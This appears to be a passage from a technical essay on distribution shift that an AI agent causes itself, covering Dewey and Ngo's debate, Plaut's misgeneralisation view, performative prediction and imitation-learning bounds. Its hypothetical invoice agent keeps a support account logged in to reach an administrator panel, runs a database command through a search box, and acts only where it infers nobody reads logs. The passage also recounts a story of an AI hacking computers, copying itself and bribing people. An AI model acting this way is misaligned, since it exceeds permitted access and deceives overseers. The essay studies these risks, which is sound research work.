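*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by which part of the problem changes. In its examples, an agent searches a grid for a target while avoiding obstacles. The agent may start on a different side, the obstacles may begin to move, or the rewards or the agent's view of the grid may change. Another category, policy implementation, concerns the agent itself, and the example is rounding the numbers from which a trained agent chooses its actions. Giving the same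 trained network a deeper search would arguably belong here too, but retraining the network to plan better would not, because that produces a different policy rather than another implementation of the old one.

#### The agent alters the network

Suppose that the new version leaves the support account logged in after using it, and that the company's real network keeps this setting from one episode to the next. From then on, the panel is one click away in every episode. The agent will more likely than not have left the account logged in by its 14th episode, and almost certainly by its 100th. Tests on fresh copies of the network would still show a violation rate of 5 percent, because each copy starts with the account logged out. Going back to the old version wouldn't help, since even an agent that plans three steps ahead can find a panel one click away.

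*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that changed its environment as it became more skilled. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees in a simulated world that never reset, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent rarely managed to chop a tree, so about ten were usually standing, and chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world that the researchers ran, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare trees when few remained. In other runs, where the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees died out permanently.

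An agent can also cause a distribution shift without improving, just by running for longer. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. They trained it in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered worlds without monsters and did not make this mistake.

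*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an aim its designers didn't intend, even though the feedback in training was correct. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, separates this from auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system alters the data through its own behaviour in pursuit of reward. The survey treats the training and deployment distributions as given only in goal misgeneralization. The tree and monster examples fit both categories, because the agent brought about the new situation and then pursued the wrong aim in it.

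People's reactions can have a similar effect. Once the invoice agent works well, the accountants may ask it to pay suppliers too, which they would never have asked of the old version. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows for this by giving each version of an agent its own distribution of user tasks. Developers can sample tasks under the current version, but they cannot sample from a candidate version's distribution until they adopt that version. To guarantee an improvement in advance, they need an upper limit on how much the change in tasks could reduce performance.

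#### The same screen offers a new option

Suppose there is no support account. Every screen has a search box for invoice numbers, and in 5 percent of the networks, outdated software runs any database command typed into the box. The old version has used the box thousands of times to look up invoices. The new version has learned enough about databases to write a command that approves the stack.

Both versions receive the same screens equally often until the new one types its command. The correct action is also the same, so this is not covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. A detector for unfamiliar screens would not find any. The old version could have typed the same command, but it could not have worked out what to type. In Carlsmith's terms, the input has become dangerous because the model has changed.

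Shah and colleagues imagine a larger case of this kind. An AI system writes improvements to software, and people click "merge" to accept them. The system has learned the goal of getting clicks. While it knows little about the world, the best way to get them is to write useful code. After reading widely on the internet, it understands what it is and who is monitoring it, and it finds a better plan, which is to hack into other computers, run copies of itself there, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The system's goal stays the same throughout, but it can find a wider range of plans as its knowledge grows.

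#### The new version holds back while watched

Finally, suppose the test networks contain made-up company names. The new version uses these names to identify networks whose logs engineers read, so it types the command only in real networks, where nobody is checking.

If the engineers leave the company names out of X, the agent will seem to act differently on the same input. If they include the names, they have an ordinary covariate shift with no overlap, because the tests contain no real names. The old version also went from made-up names to real ones when the company released it, but its violation rate stayed at zero. The change in names causes harm only when an agent can both recognise a test and use the search box against the company.

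### The exchange between Dewey and Ngo

AI safety researchers Daniel Dewey and Richard Ngo argued about cases like these in the comments under Dewey's post *My understanding of the alignment problem* (2021). Dewey had described two main ways training could produce harmful models.

One problem that can arise as a system becomes more capable has been called evaluation breakdown. As a model's behaviour becomes more sophisticated, the people or programs that score it can no longer fully understand what it is doing. The model can then get good scores by hiding bad results, much as a company with more money and expertise than its regulators can hide information from them.

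In high-level distribution shift, the basic workings of the model's surroundings stay the same, so the model remains competent, but something about the wider situation changes. Dewey's examples include a model that commits fraud once it can get away with it, and one that keeps maximising a company's profit during a national emergency.

Ngo objected that the second category missed the main worry. A model might stay in one environment throughout training and simply become more intelligent, until it realised that it could make a treacherous turn, meaning a betrayal that it delays until it can succeed. Humans likewise developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species while still in their ancestral environment, and changed their surroundings only afterwards. Ngo described the shift as "downstream of the underlying problem", and added that everything in the real world shifts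 all the time, so the concept rules out little.

Dewey replied that both cases fit. If a model becomes able to find new harmful behaviour in some situations, then either its evaluators fail to recognise the harm, which is evaluation breakdown, or the situations arise in use but not in training, which is distribution shift. In his view, it would be "sloppy training work" to object that yesterday's version behaved well in the same situation, because nobody should expect a later version to behave as an earlier one did. Humans changed their environment a great deal and then did harm in the new one, which he considered a clear case of shift. He allowed that less standard training methods might fail in ways that fit neither category.

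#### What the invoice agent shows about Dewey's reply

Dewey is right that the old version's record gives the engineers no assurance about the new one. Learning theory supports this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive guarantees from testing by fixing the trained model and then drawing fresh tests, so the guarantee covers only that model. Dewey's categories also handle the search-box command well. The command appears in training and earns reward, and the engineers only have to notice it. If they don't, the failure is evaluation breakdown, and distribution shift isn't needed to explain it.

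His answer is weaker as practical advice, because it assumes that somebody can test each new version before it does harm. This is easy in a simulation, but training may change the model 10,000 times, and giving every intermediate version 59 test episodes would take 590,000 episodes. Outside a simulation, the first version to find an option may also be the first to use it, as in Krueger's scenario of a system that escapes during training. The developers would then have had no safe way to test that version, though they would still have been wrong to rely on the previous one.

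#### What it shows about Ngo's objection

Ngo is right about the cause in the original example. If the engineers set the planning depth back to three steps, the violations stop. The violations did not require any change to the network, and the unfamiliar screen appears in the logs only because the agent's planning led it there.

An engineer who monitors only for changes in the screens the agent visits will learn of the problem when the agent opens the panel. Measuring how many steps ahead each version can plan gives an earlier warning, provided the engineer knows that the route to the panel takes six steps.

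But he goes too far in concluding that the danger comes from a system's cognition and not from shifts in its environment. The IT department's new menus made the old version dangerous without improving its planning, and a six-step planner is harmless in a network with no old support account. Violations depend on both the agent and the network. Of the four combinations of planning depth and route length, only the short planner with the long route avoids them.

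### Whether every catastrophe counts as a shift

In his last reply, Ngo asked whether Dewey's definition made every catastrophe a distributional shift, since no catastrophe had happened in training. He argued that shifts were not an interesting way to describe what was going on, though he did not deny that they occur before catastrophes. He compared the description to saying that humans are dangerous because some of them now live in different places from their ancestors, an analogy he called unfair. That is true of most dangerous behaviour, but it explains very little.

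The formal definition excludes some cases. If the data are the starting conditions, the invoice agent's violations rise without any shift. Bad luck in testing doesn't count as a shift either. Suppose the route to the panel exists in one in 100,000 episodes, both in training and in use, and the engineers test the new version on 10,000 episodes. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of those episodes contains the route. When the agent later opens the panel in use, the distribution has not changed, and the tests missed the problem because the sample was too small.

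Dewey spoke more loosely of failures that occur because "we didn't train it on a similar enough situation", a phrase that covers both a real shift and an unlucky sample. Ngo's objection therefore counts more against his wording than against the mathematics.

The definition of shift compares distributions of X, so whether a shift has occurred depends on which variables someone chooses to include in X. If X includes the date, training and use have no common support, because use always comes later. By that measure, even a spam filter that works perfectly has undergone a total shift. If X includes the agent's version number, every update is a shift as well. Someone who can choose X after an accident can therefore always find a shift to blame for it.

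The description is informative when engineers can use it to decide beforehand what to vary in their tests. If it says "the company names are real and nobody is reading the logs", they can put realistic names into the test networks or read a random sample of the real logs. A description such as "the date is different" doesn't help them in this way. But engineers have to think of the relevant feature before they can describe it, and this gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, since it may find uses for a search box that have not occurred to them. Ngo's complaint is strongest here, because a list of shifts to test for reflects the options people know about, and the worry is about options the system finds before they do.

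### Misalignment as misgeneralisation

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defends a view close to Dewey's. Plaut argues that developers would presumably not release a system that did bad things in training, so if it does bad things afterwards, the likely reason is a difference between training and use. Plaut calls the resulting failure misgeneralisation.

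Plaut sees two difficulties with defining alignment by an agent's true goal. An agent that cares only about making paperclips, and would break the law to make more, acts well as long as it has no opportunity to break the law. And nobody can observe an agent's true goal directly, if it even has a coherent one. Plaut therefore defines alignment by behaviour. An agent that acts aligned in one situation is aligned in that situation, and the remaining question is whether it will also act aligned in others. For a deceptive agent, the critical shift is from being supervised to being unsupervised.

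Plaut's framing fits the version that holds back while watched. Supervision becomes part of X, and because every test has the value "watched", the engineers have no data for "unwatched". This turns a claim about hidden motives into one about missing support, which engineers can at least partly check by varying how closely they appear to be watching. But leaving supervision changes nothing for the old version, so the shift alone doesn't explain the harm. The two versions also have identical test records, although one has never thought of the command and the other is waiting to use it. Plaut grants that talk of goals remains useful for this sort of distinction, such as the one between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and an agent that isn't trying.

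Plaut also accepts several exceptions, which protect the view from Ngo's charge that it is trivial. Plaut does not count a failure as misgeneralisation if it already occurred in training and the developers either missed it because it was rare or saw it and released the system anyway. The other exceptions are harm that arises when several agents interact although each behaves safely on its own, and most of the technical problems behind privacy concerns. The invoice agent's 5 percent falls under the first exception if the engineers saw the violations in simulation and released the new version anyway.

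Some shifts raise questions that the training data can't settle. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. One day a vase is in the way, and nothing in the robot's training indicates whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Likewise, logs from networks with no route to the panel fit the rules "never open the panel" and "open it whenever that helps" equally well.

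Plaut proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or fall back on something safe. Plaut and colleagues have proved theorems about such agents in some settings, but recognising unfamiliar situations has been difficult in practice. They tested the approach in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin on levels where it is always at the right-hand end. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent hand over to a mentor when its situation seemed unfamiliar. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. Under the other, the longer a level went on, the more likely the agent was to have asked, which works in CoinRun because running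 to the wrong place does no harm.

A coin in a new place changes what is on the screen, but the search box looks exactly as it did in training, and the new version of the agent may be quite sure which command to type. To catch this case, a detector would have to compare what the agent is about to do with what earlier versions did on the same screen. An agent that holds back while watched would not volunteer this information. Plaut expects a misaligned agent to misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, and presents the method as part of training an agent to be aligned, rather than as a way to catch one that is already misaligned.

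## Letting the target distribution depend on the model

When engineers adapt a spam filter to a new customer, the target distribution is set before they build the filter. For the company with the invoice agent, the target distribution depends on which version of the agent it installs, because versions differ in how often their episodes reach the administrator panel. The most direct way to repair the theory is to replace the fixed target distribution with a function of the model.

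### A distribution for every model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the target distribution depend on the model when people act on its predictions. The paper's opening example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. A borrower with a high predicted risk gets a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the outcome. The paper calls such predictions performative.

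Their central device is a response map, D, which takes a model h and returns D(h), the distribution of data that results from deploying h. An exogenous target is the special case in which D(h) is the same for every h. The bank usually doesn't know the map, but the theory assumes that the map never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution both times.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

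PR(h) = E[ℓ(Z; h)], with Z drawn from D(h),

where Z is an input with its label, ℓ is the loss and E means the average. Because h now affects both the loss and the data, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produced, so a bank that retrains a stable model on its own results gets the same model back. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, data from a stable model cannot refute its optimality.

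Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. Suppose that without any forecasts, 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would default. Each percentage point above 50 in the bank's forecast for a group adds 0.2 points to that group's default rate, and each point below 50 subtracts 0.2. If the bank forecasts 70 percent for the first group, 74 percent default. It retrains and forecasts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. Further retraining soon brings both figures to 75 percent, where the forecast is exactly right and the model is stable.

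The stable model is not the optimal one. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the stable forecasts of 75 and 25 percent have an average loss of 0.1875. Forecasts of 83.3 and 16.7 percent push the default rates to 76.7 and 23.3 percent. They miss these rates by nearly 7 percentage points, but their average loss is lower, at 0.1833, because outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are further from 50 percent. The bank has reduced its loss partly by driving more of the first group into default. A low performative risk therefore means only that the loss the bank chose is small, and the model's influence may still be harmful.

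### When retraining settles down

Retraining worked for this bank because borrowers responded only weakly to the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues turn this into a condition called sensitivity. Let θ be a model's parameters, the list of numbers that training adjusts. The response map is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two lists of parameters. On the left, W is the earth mover's distance: picture each distribution as a heap of earth, and W is the least average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one heap into the other. The condition therefore says that a small change in the model causes at most a small change in the data.

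Two more numbers describe the loss. The loss is strongly convex with constant γ if it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature γ when the parameters move. It is smooth with constant β if its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

This is because the data from two models a distance of 1 apart differ by at most ε, and models retrained on those data differ by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together.

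*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve centred on εθ. The loss is half the squared distance between θ and the data, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining moves θ to the centre of the data, which multiplies it by ε. If θ starts at 8 and ε is 0.5, θ moves to 4, 2 and 1, approaching 0. If ε is 1.5, θ moves to 12, 18 and 27 and keeps growing.

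Without a condition of this kind, there may be no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each round of retraining flips the forecast from 0 to 1 or back. Real outcomes can also jump at a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps there.

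Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. In the flipping example, suppose it forecasts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcomes are then 1 and 0 equally often, and the average squared error is 0.2601. The best single forecast for those outcomes, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25, so retraining would gain almost nothing. They proved that one can find such mixtures without any restriction on the response map, by using a learning algorithm that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed model in hindsight.

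A second paper by the pair, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows that this takes roughly d log(1/a) deployments for a convex loss and a model with d parameters, where a is the permitted shortfall from perfect stability. When a is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. With 100 parameters and a shortfall of 0.001, the formula gives about 690 deployments, ignoring constants. Each one is a real release, because the institution learns how people respond to a model only by deploying it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when responses are strong, even if they are continuous.

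Stability protects a developer from endless retraining, but it does not limit harm. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have a much higher performative risk than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two models, but the bound grows with ε and again requires a strongly convex loss.

### The Ben-David bound with a moving target

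Institutions in this theory can deploy a model, watch what happens and try again. Chen and colleagues ask what an institution can know before its first deployment, when it has only source data, a problem they call induced domain adaptation.

In their example, a lender's scoring rule gives savings a weight of +5 and debt a weight of −10. An applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 in savings uses all the savings to pay down the debt. Each dollar moved subtracts 5 points and adds 10, so the applicant's score rises, although their net worth is unchanged. If the lender had given savings and debt weights of equal size, moving the money would not have changed the score. Two scoring rules applied to the same applicants can therefore lead to different data.

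Chen and colleagues define the induced risk of h as its error rate on D(h), which is the performative risk with the 0-or-1 loss. Their first theorem limits it:

PR(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + ½d(h) + λ(h).

This is the Ben-David bound with D(h) as the target, so the divergence d(h) and the joint error λ(h) now depend on the model. It needs no new proof, because D(h) is a single distribution for any fixed h, and the original bound holds for any pair of distributions.

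The engineers no longer know the divergence before choosing h. Suppose filter A gets 2 percent of source mail wrong and filter B gets 1 percent wrong. With an exogenous target, the other two terms are the same for both filters, so B has the lower ceiling. Now suppose spammers can get past B by changing one common word, while getting past A takes more effort. Half the divergence might then be 0.30 for B and 0.05 for A. If λ(h) is 0.03 for both, the ceiling is 0.34 for B and 0.10 for A. Training to minimize source error would pick B, and the company would learn B's divergence only after releasing it.

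The engineers could recover a bound that holds in advance by using the largest divergence and joint error that any rule in the family would cause. But then one rule that provokes a drastic response would loosen the bound for all the others.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on unavoidable error. Suppose half of the source applicants are creditworthy and the lender's rule approves half of all source applicants. After applicants respond, 70 percent are creditworthy but the rule approves only 54 percent. The share of creditworthy applicants has risen by 20 points and the share of approvals by 4. The rule's error rates before and after the response must therefore add up to at least 16 percent, so at least one of them is 8 percent or more.

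Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an institution generally can't compute D(h), the distribution that model h induces, without deploying h. They mainly get around this by assuming a model of how people respond. In one such model, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those within a distance B below the approval threshold try to raise their score. Let e be the source error of the rule with the lowest induced risk. The best rule on the source data then has an induced risk at most √(2Be/3) above the lowest possible. If B is 0.15 and e is 0.04, that is about 6 percentage points. In experiments with simulated data and real credit scores, the measured gaps stayed within the upper bounds. However, the researchers programmed the responses, so the experiments do not show whether real borrowers would behave as the model assumes.

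### What a learner can do if it knows the response

Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask whether learning is still possible in principle. A family of hypotheses is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably find a hypothesis almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution. In the performative version, all the examples come from the source, but the algorithm must find a hypothesis whose performative risk is close to the lowest in the family.

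The answer depends on the kind of response. In one of Kirev and colleagues' examples, the stress of hearing that a disease will get worse makes a patient more likely to get worse. If the original chance was p, it becomes (1 − a)p + a, where a is the strength of the effect. With a = 0.2, a chance of 50 percent rises to 60 percent. A learner who knows a can use old records to work out how often each classifier would be wrong after deployment, and so choose the best one without deploying any. Kirev and colleagues proved that every family that is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense remains PAC learnable under linear responses of this kind.

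If the learner knows the strength of the response only roughly, some error remains however much data it has. Let u be the combined width of the ranges in which the unknown constants lie. In the worst case, any algorithm's risk is at least u/4 above the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1/2. If the response is unrestricted, learning is impossible.

Kirev and colleagues also cover responses that change both inputs and labels, under stricter assumptions. The new distribution must stay within the support of the old one, which rules out cases like the Portuguese mail. The importance weights must have a known upper bound, and the change at each input may depend only on the classifier's answer for that input. The learner still has to know the response map.

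When the effect was strong in their experiments, the method used such knowledge to reach an accuracy of up to 100 percent by predicting outcomes that the predictions themselves made certain. For the patients, this would mean telling everyone that the disease will get worse.

David Krueger, who described the scenario of an escape during training, had raised a similar concern in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift". A content recommender, for example, can improve its results by learning what its users like or by changing who its users are. Designers want the first method and may not notice that training also rewards the second. Such an incentive can stay hidden for a long time and then appear when somebody changes the learning algorithm or the way it is trained, so the paper recommends managing the incentives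 directly. In performative prediction, by contrast, the response map gives the data that follow from a model whether or not training rewarded the model for causing them.

### Estimating the response from earlier reactions

The response map is hard to know, so *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) instead uses the share of people who have already reacted. Suppose a company tests a navigation app on n drivers in San Francisco, and m of them change their route because of its predictions. The company uses the response rate, m/n, to estimate how drivers in the whole Bay Area will react.

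Rodemann and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. They assume a strongly convex and smooth loss, and a sensitivity condition under which small changes in the model or the current data cause only small changes in the next data. They admit that strong convexity is restrictive, but argue that developers can at least check it, because they choose the loss. The losses used to train large neural networks are generally not strongly convex.

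Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. The researchers treat these changes as responses to a model that assigns people to job training. With 95 percent confidence, the retrained model's average loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3. Random sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the response for 0.29. A response rate of 3 percent is enough to make the guarantee quite weak, since a model that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale.

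This figure applies when only the sample has reacted. If the population will react too, the company has to allow for a worse case, in which drivers in San Francisco follow the predictions and make them come true while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Repeated retraining can loosen the guarantee further. Each round adds to one term in the bound on the sample's drift, and each addition is the previous one multiplied by a constant factor that depends on the sensitivity and the loss. After ten rounds, the response contributes roughly twice as much as after one round if the factor is 0.5, and more than 100 times as much if it is 1.5.

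Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the more a model changes its data, the less reliably anyone can learn from those data. But the changed data are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond to the model, so the researchers advise developers to keep the original model, trained before anyone reacted, and to use all the later samples for that estimate.

### Applying the response map to the invoice agent

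A response map can describe the invoice agent's shift. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, because the choice of policy affects the states and actions in the data. Let D(h) be the distribution of screens and actions when version h is in use. The panel has probability 0 under D(h₃) and 0.05 under D(h₆). This is more informative than P(X, Y | E = eₛ) ≠ P(X, Y | E = eₜ), because it includes the version change that caused the difference.

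If the agent leaves the support account logged in, deploying the same version twice gives different results, which cannot happen under the original theory. Rodemann and colleagues use an extended theory in which the map gives the next distribution from both the model and the current distribution. This explains why going back to the old version fails. If the agent holds back while engineers are watching, the map in the tests differs from the map in real use, so measuring one does not reveal the other.

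D(h) has no separate variable for capability. The distribution may change because the new version of the model is more capable, more careful or just different. The theory can therefore describe a shift caused by growing capability but can't distinguish it from other shifts the model causes.

#### A jump breaks the sensitivity condition

Bounding the harm is harder. Suppose the new version isn't sure that the route to the panel works. It multiplies the panel's 20 points by its confidence, c, and takes the route if the result is more than the 2 points it can earn by filing two invoices, so the threshold is c = 0.1. At c = 0.0999 it never opens the panel, and at c = 0.1001 it opens the panel in 5 percent of episodes. A change of 0.0002 in one parameter changes the violation rate by 0.05, which is 250 times as much. A smaller step across the threshold would give a larger ratio, so no finite ε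 is large enough.

Choosing a different distance doesn't solve this. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies methods that give a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It measures shift by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, which suits a violation rate. But its guarantees also require the response's sensitivity constant to be below 1, and it proves an impossibility result for constants of 1 or more.

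Past measurements could also mislead the engineers. If they had deployed versions with confidences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, they would have found no violations and might have concluded that the response was flat. The method of Rodemann and colleagues has the same weakness here, because their formula for the population's response rate gives an upper limit of zero if nobody in the sample has reacted, however small the sample. Kirev and colleagues' result doesn't apply, because the panel lies outside the support of the old data.

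#### Responses may be smoother in practice

One could reply that the example is unusually abrupt because all its routes have the same length. Each borrower at a bank either pays off a debt or doesn't, but the totals across thousands of borrowers may change gradually. The same may be true of violations across many networks, if their routes differ in length. Suppose that 5 percent of networks have a route to the panel, with lengths spread evenly from 4 to 53 clicks. Each extra step of planning then raises the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the engineers see the first violations long before the rate reaches 5 percent.

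Randomness in the agent's choices also gives early warning. Suppose the odds of choosing the panel over the invoices are e^(20c − 2) to 1, a common kind of rule for random choice. An agent with a confidence of 0.05 would then take the route in 27 percent of the episodes that have one, so violations would appear well below the old threshold. There is less warning when the agent's choices are less random. If differences in points count ten times as much, the same agent takes the route about once in 22,000 such episodes.

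The mathematical conditions may also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that updated its model in small steps while loan applicants adjusted their records to suit the model. The updates converged for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met their theorem's condition for that method.

Changes in the model can also be measured by its predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. Two versions of the invoice agent are then close if they choose the same actions, however much their parameters differ, and the jump at c = 0.1 counts as a large change. The engineers can check for this jump by showing the new version recorded screens without carrying out its clicks. This would reveal the first click towards the panel, provided that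 the agent behaves the same way during the check as in actual use.

How much these replies help depends on where the option comes from. If the routes differ in length, the rise is gradual, but if all the vulnerable networks run the same outdated software, the first model version to work out the database command can use it in all of them. Farina and Perdomo think discontinuities are common even in ordinary uses of prediction, because people often act on thresholds, and they call the usual restrictions "patently false in practice". Their method avoids those restrictions but requires deploying many models.

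#### Nobody has measured the response to an untried model

The sensitivity condition lets engineers make predictions about models they haven't deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a limit on how fast the risk can change lets a learner use the models it has already tried to estimate the risk of untried ones. If one version has a measured violation rate of 1 percent, and the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance between versions, then a version 0.2 units away has a rate of at most 3 percent. But the limit has to hold for every version in between, including those nobody has run. Records of earlier versions can show that a proposed limit is too low, but not that it is high enough.

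The engineers can avoid the problem in a simulated network by running the new version and counting violations. For Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, they would need to know D(h) before deploying h, and they cannot learn it from the response map.

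## Shift caused by a learner's own actions in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on this problem long before the term "performative prediction" was coined. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell pointed out that a learned policy influences its own future test inputs, while standard training methods assume that it doesn't. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), they described an interactive approach as a natural way to handle such problems. The worry that Krueger and Yudkowsky raise is therefore an old one, and remedies exist, but each remedy comes with assumptions, and dangerous inputs violate several of them.

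The visited-state distribution of a policy π is a response map for agents, so it can keep the notation D(π). Let Dₜ(π) be the distribution of the agent's situation at step t if it has followed π until then. Over T steps,

D(π) = (1/T) Σ Dₜ(π), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T.

An invoice episode of six clicks contains seven screens, counting the first. The new version of the agent ends on the administrator panel in 5 percent of episodes, so the panel's share of its visited-state distribution is 0.05/7, or about 0.7 percent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) assumes that the agent's surroundings are unknown and complex. In that case, engineers cannot calculate D(π) and can only sample it by running π.

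### Small errors that compound

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. For example, a program records what a person sees and does while driving a car around a track, and training searches for the policy that best predicts the person's steering. The source distribution is the distribution of states the expert visited. The target is the distribution of states the learner itself visits, which moves away from the expert's as soon as the learner makes a mistake.

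Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost over T steps. Let π* be the expert's policy and ε the learner's error rate in the expert's situations. Ross and Bagnell proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If the learner makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 and drives for 100 steps, T²ε is 100. This is the largest possible total cost, so the bound rules nothing out.

In some problems the cost does grow with the square of the time, so a better proof would not help much. Suppose that any mistake puts the car in a ditch, where it stays, with a cost of 1 on every remaining step. The expert never drove into the ditch, so the recordings don't show how to get out, and the 1 percent error rate doesn't include mistakes made there. The expected cost is about 2 over 20 steps and about 37 over 100 steps. If each mistake affected only a single step, the expected cost over 100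 steps would be 1.

Ross and colleagues cite a similar example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training, the program receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. An error rate of 1 percent in training can lead to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

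Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action. The engineers add these examples to the old ones, train a new version on all of them, and repeat. At the end, they keep the version that performs best in validation. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

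For this method, the T² in the bound becomes a T:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

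The size of u depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If the expert needs three steps to get back on the road, u is about 3. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, uTε is then about 3, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. But if a mistake wrecks the car, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as high as 100, which makes uTε equal to the earlier bound.

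DAgger also requires the engineers to let a partly trained learner drive so they can see where it goes. This is harmless in a racing game, but on one of Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, the learner might cause the catastrophe before the expert could label anything.

The shift in imitation learning also differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which grows with skill. An imitator leaves the expert's situations because it makes mistakes, so the shift shrinks as the imitator improves. As its error rate falls to zero, the distribution of states it visits approaches the expert's. A shift that grows with skill is more likely in an agent that seeks reward than in one that copies.

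### Limiting how much each update changes

The invoice agent seeks reward. Suppose an episode lasts six steps and the agent can start filing from any screen. When there is a route to the panel, the old version of the agent earns 2 points and the new version earns 20.

Reinforcement learning theory gives a way to divide this difference of 18 points among the clicks. The advantage of an action is the change in total reward if the agent takes that action once and otherwise follows the old policy. The new version's first click towards the panel has an advantage of −1, because it leaves the old version five steps, enough for only one invoice. The second click has an advantage of 0, because four steps are still enough for one invoice. The third brings the panel within three clicks, where the old version would find it, so the reward rises from 1 to 20 and the advantage is 19. The old version would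 also make the last three clicks, so each has an advantage of 0, and the six advantages add up to 18.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this kind of accounting always works. If η(π) is the average reward under π and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s, then

η(π′) − η(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the situations that the new policy π′ visits, but before the update, the engineers have data only from the old policy's situations. In those, the two versions of the invoice agent differ only in the first click, which has an advantage of −1. The engineers would estimate that the new version earns 1 point less in episodes with a route, when it really earns 18 points more.

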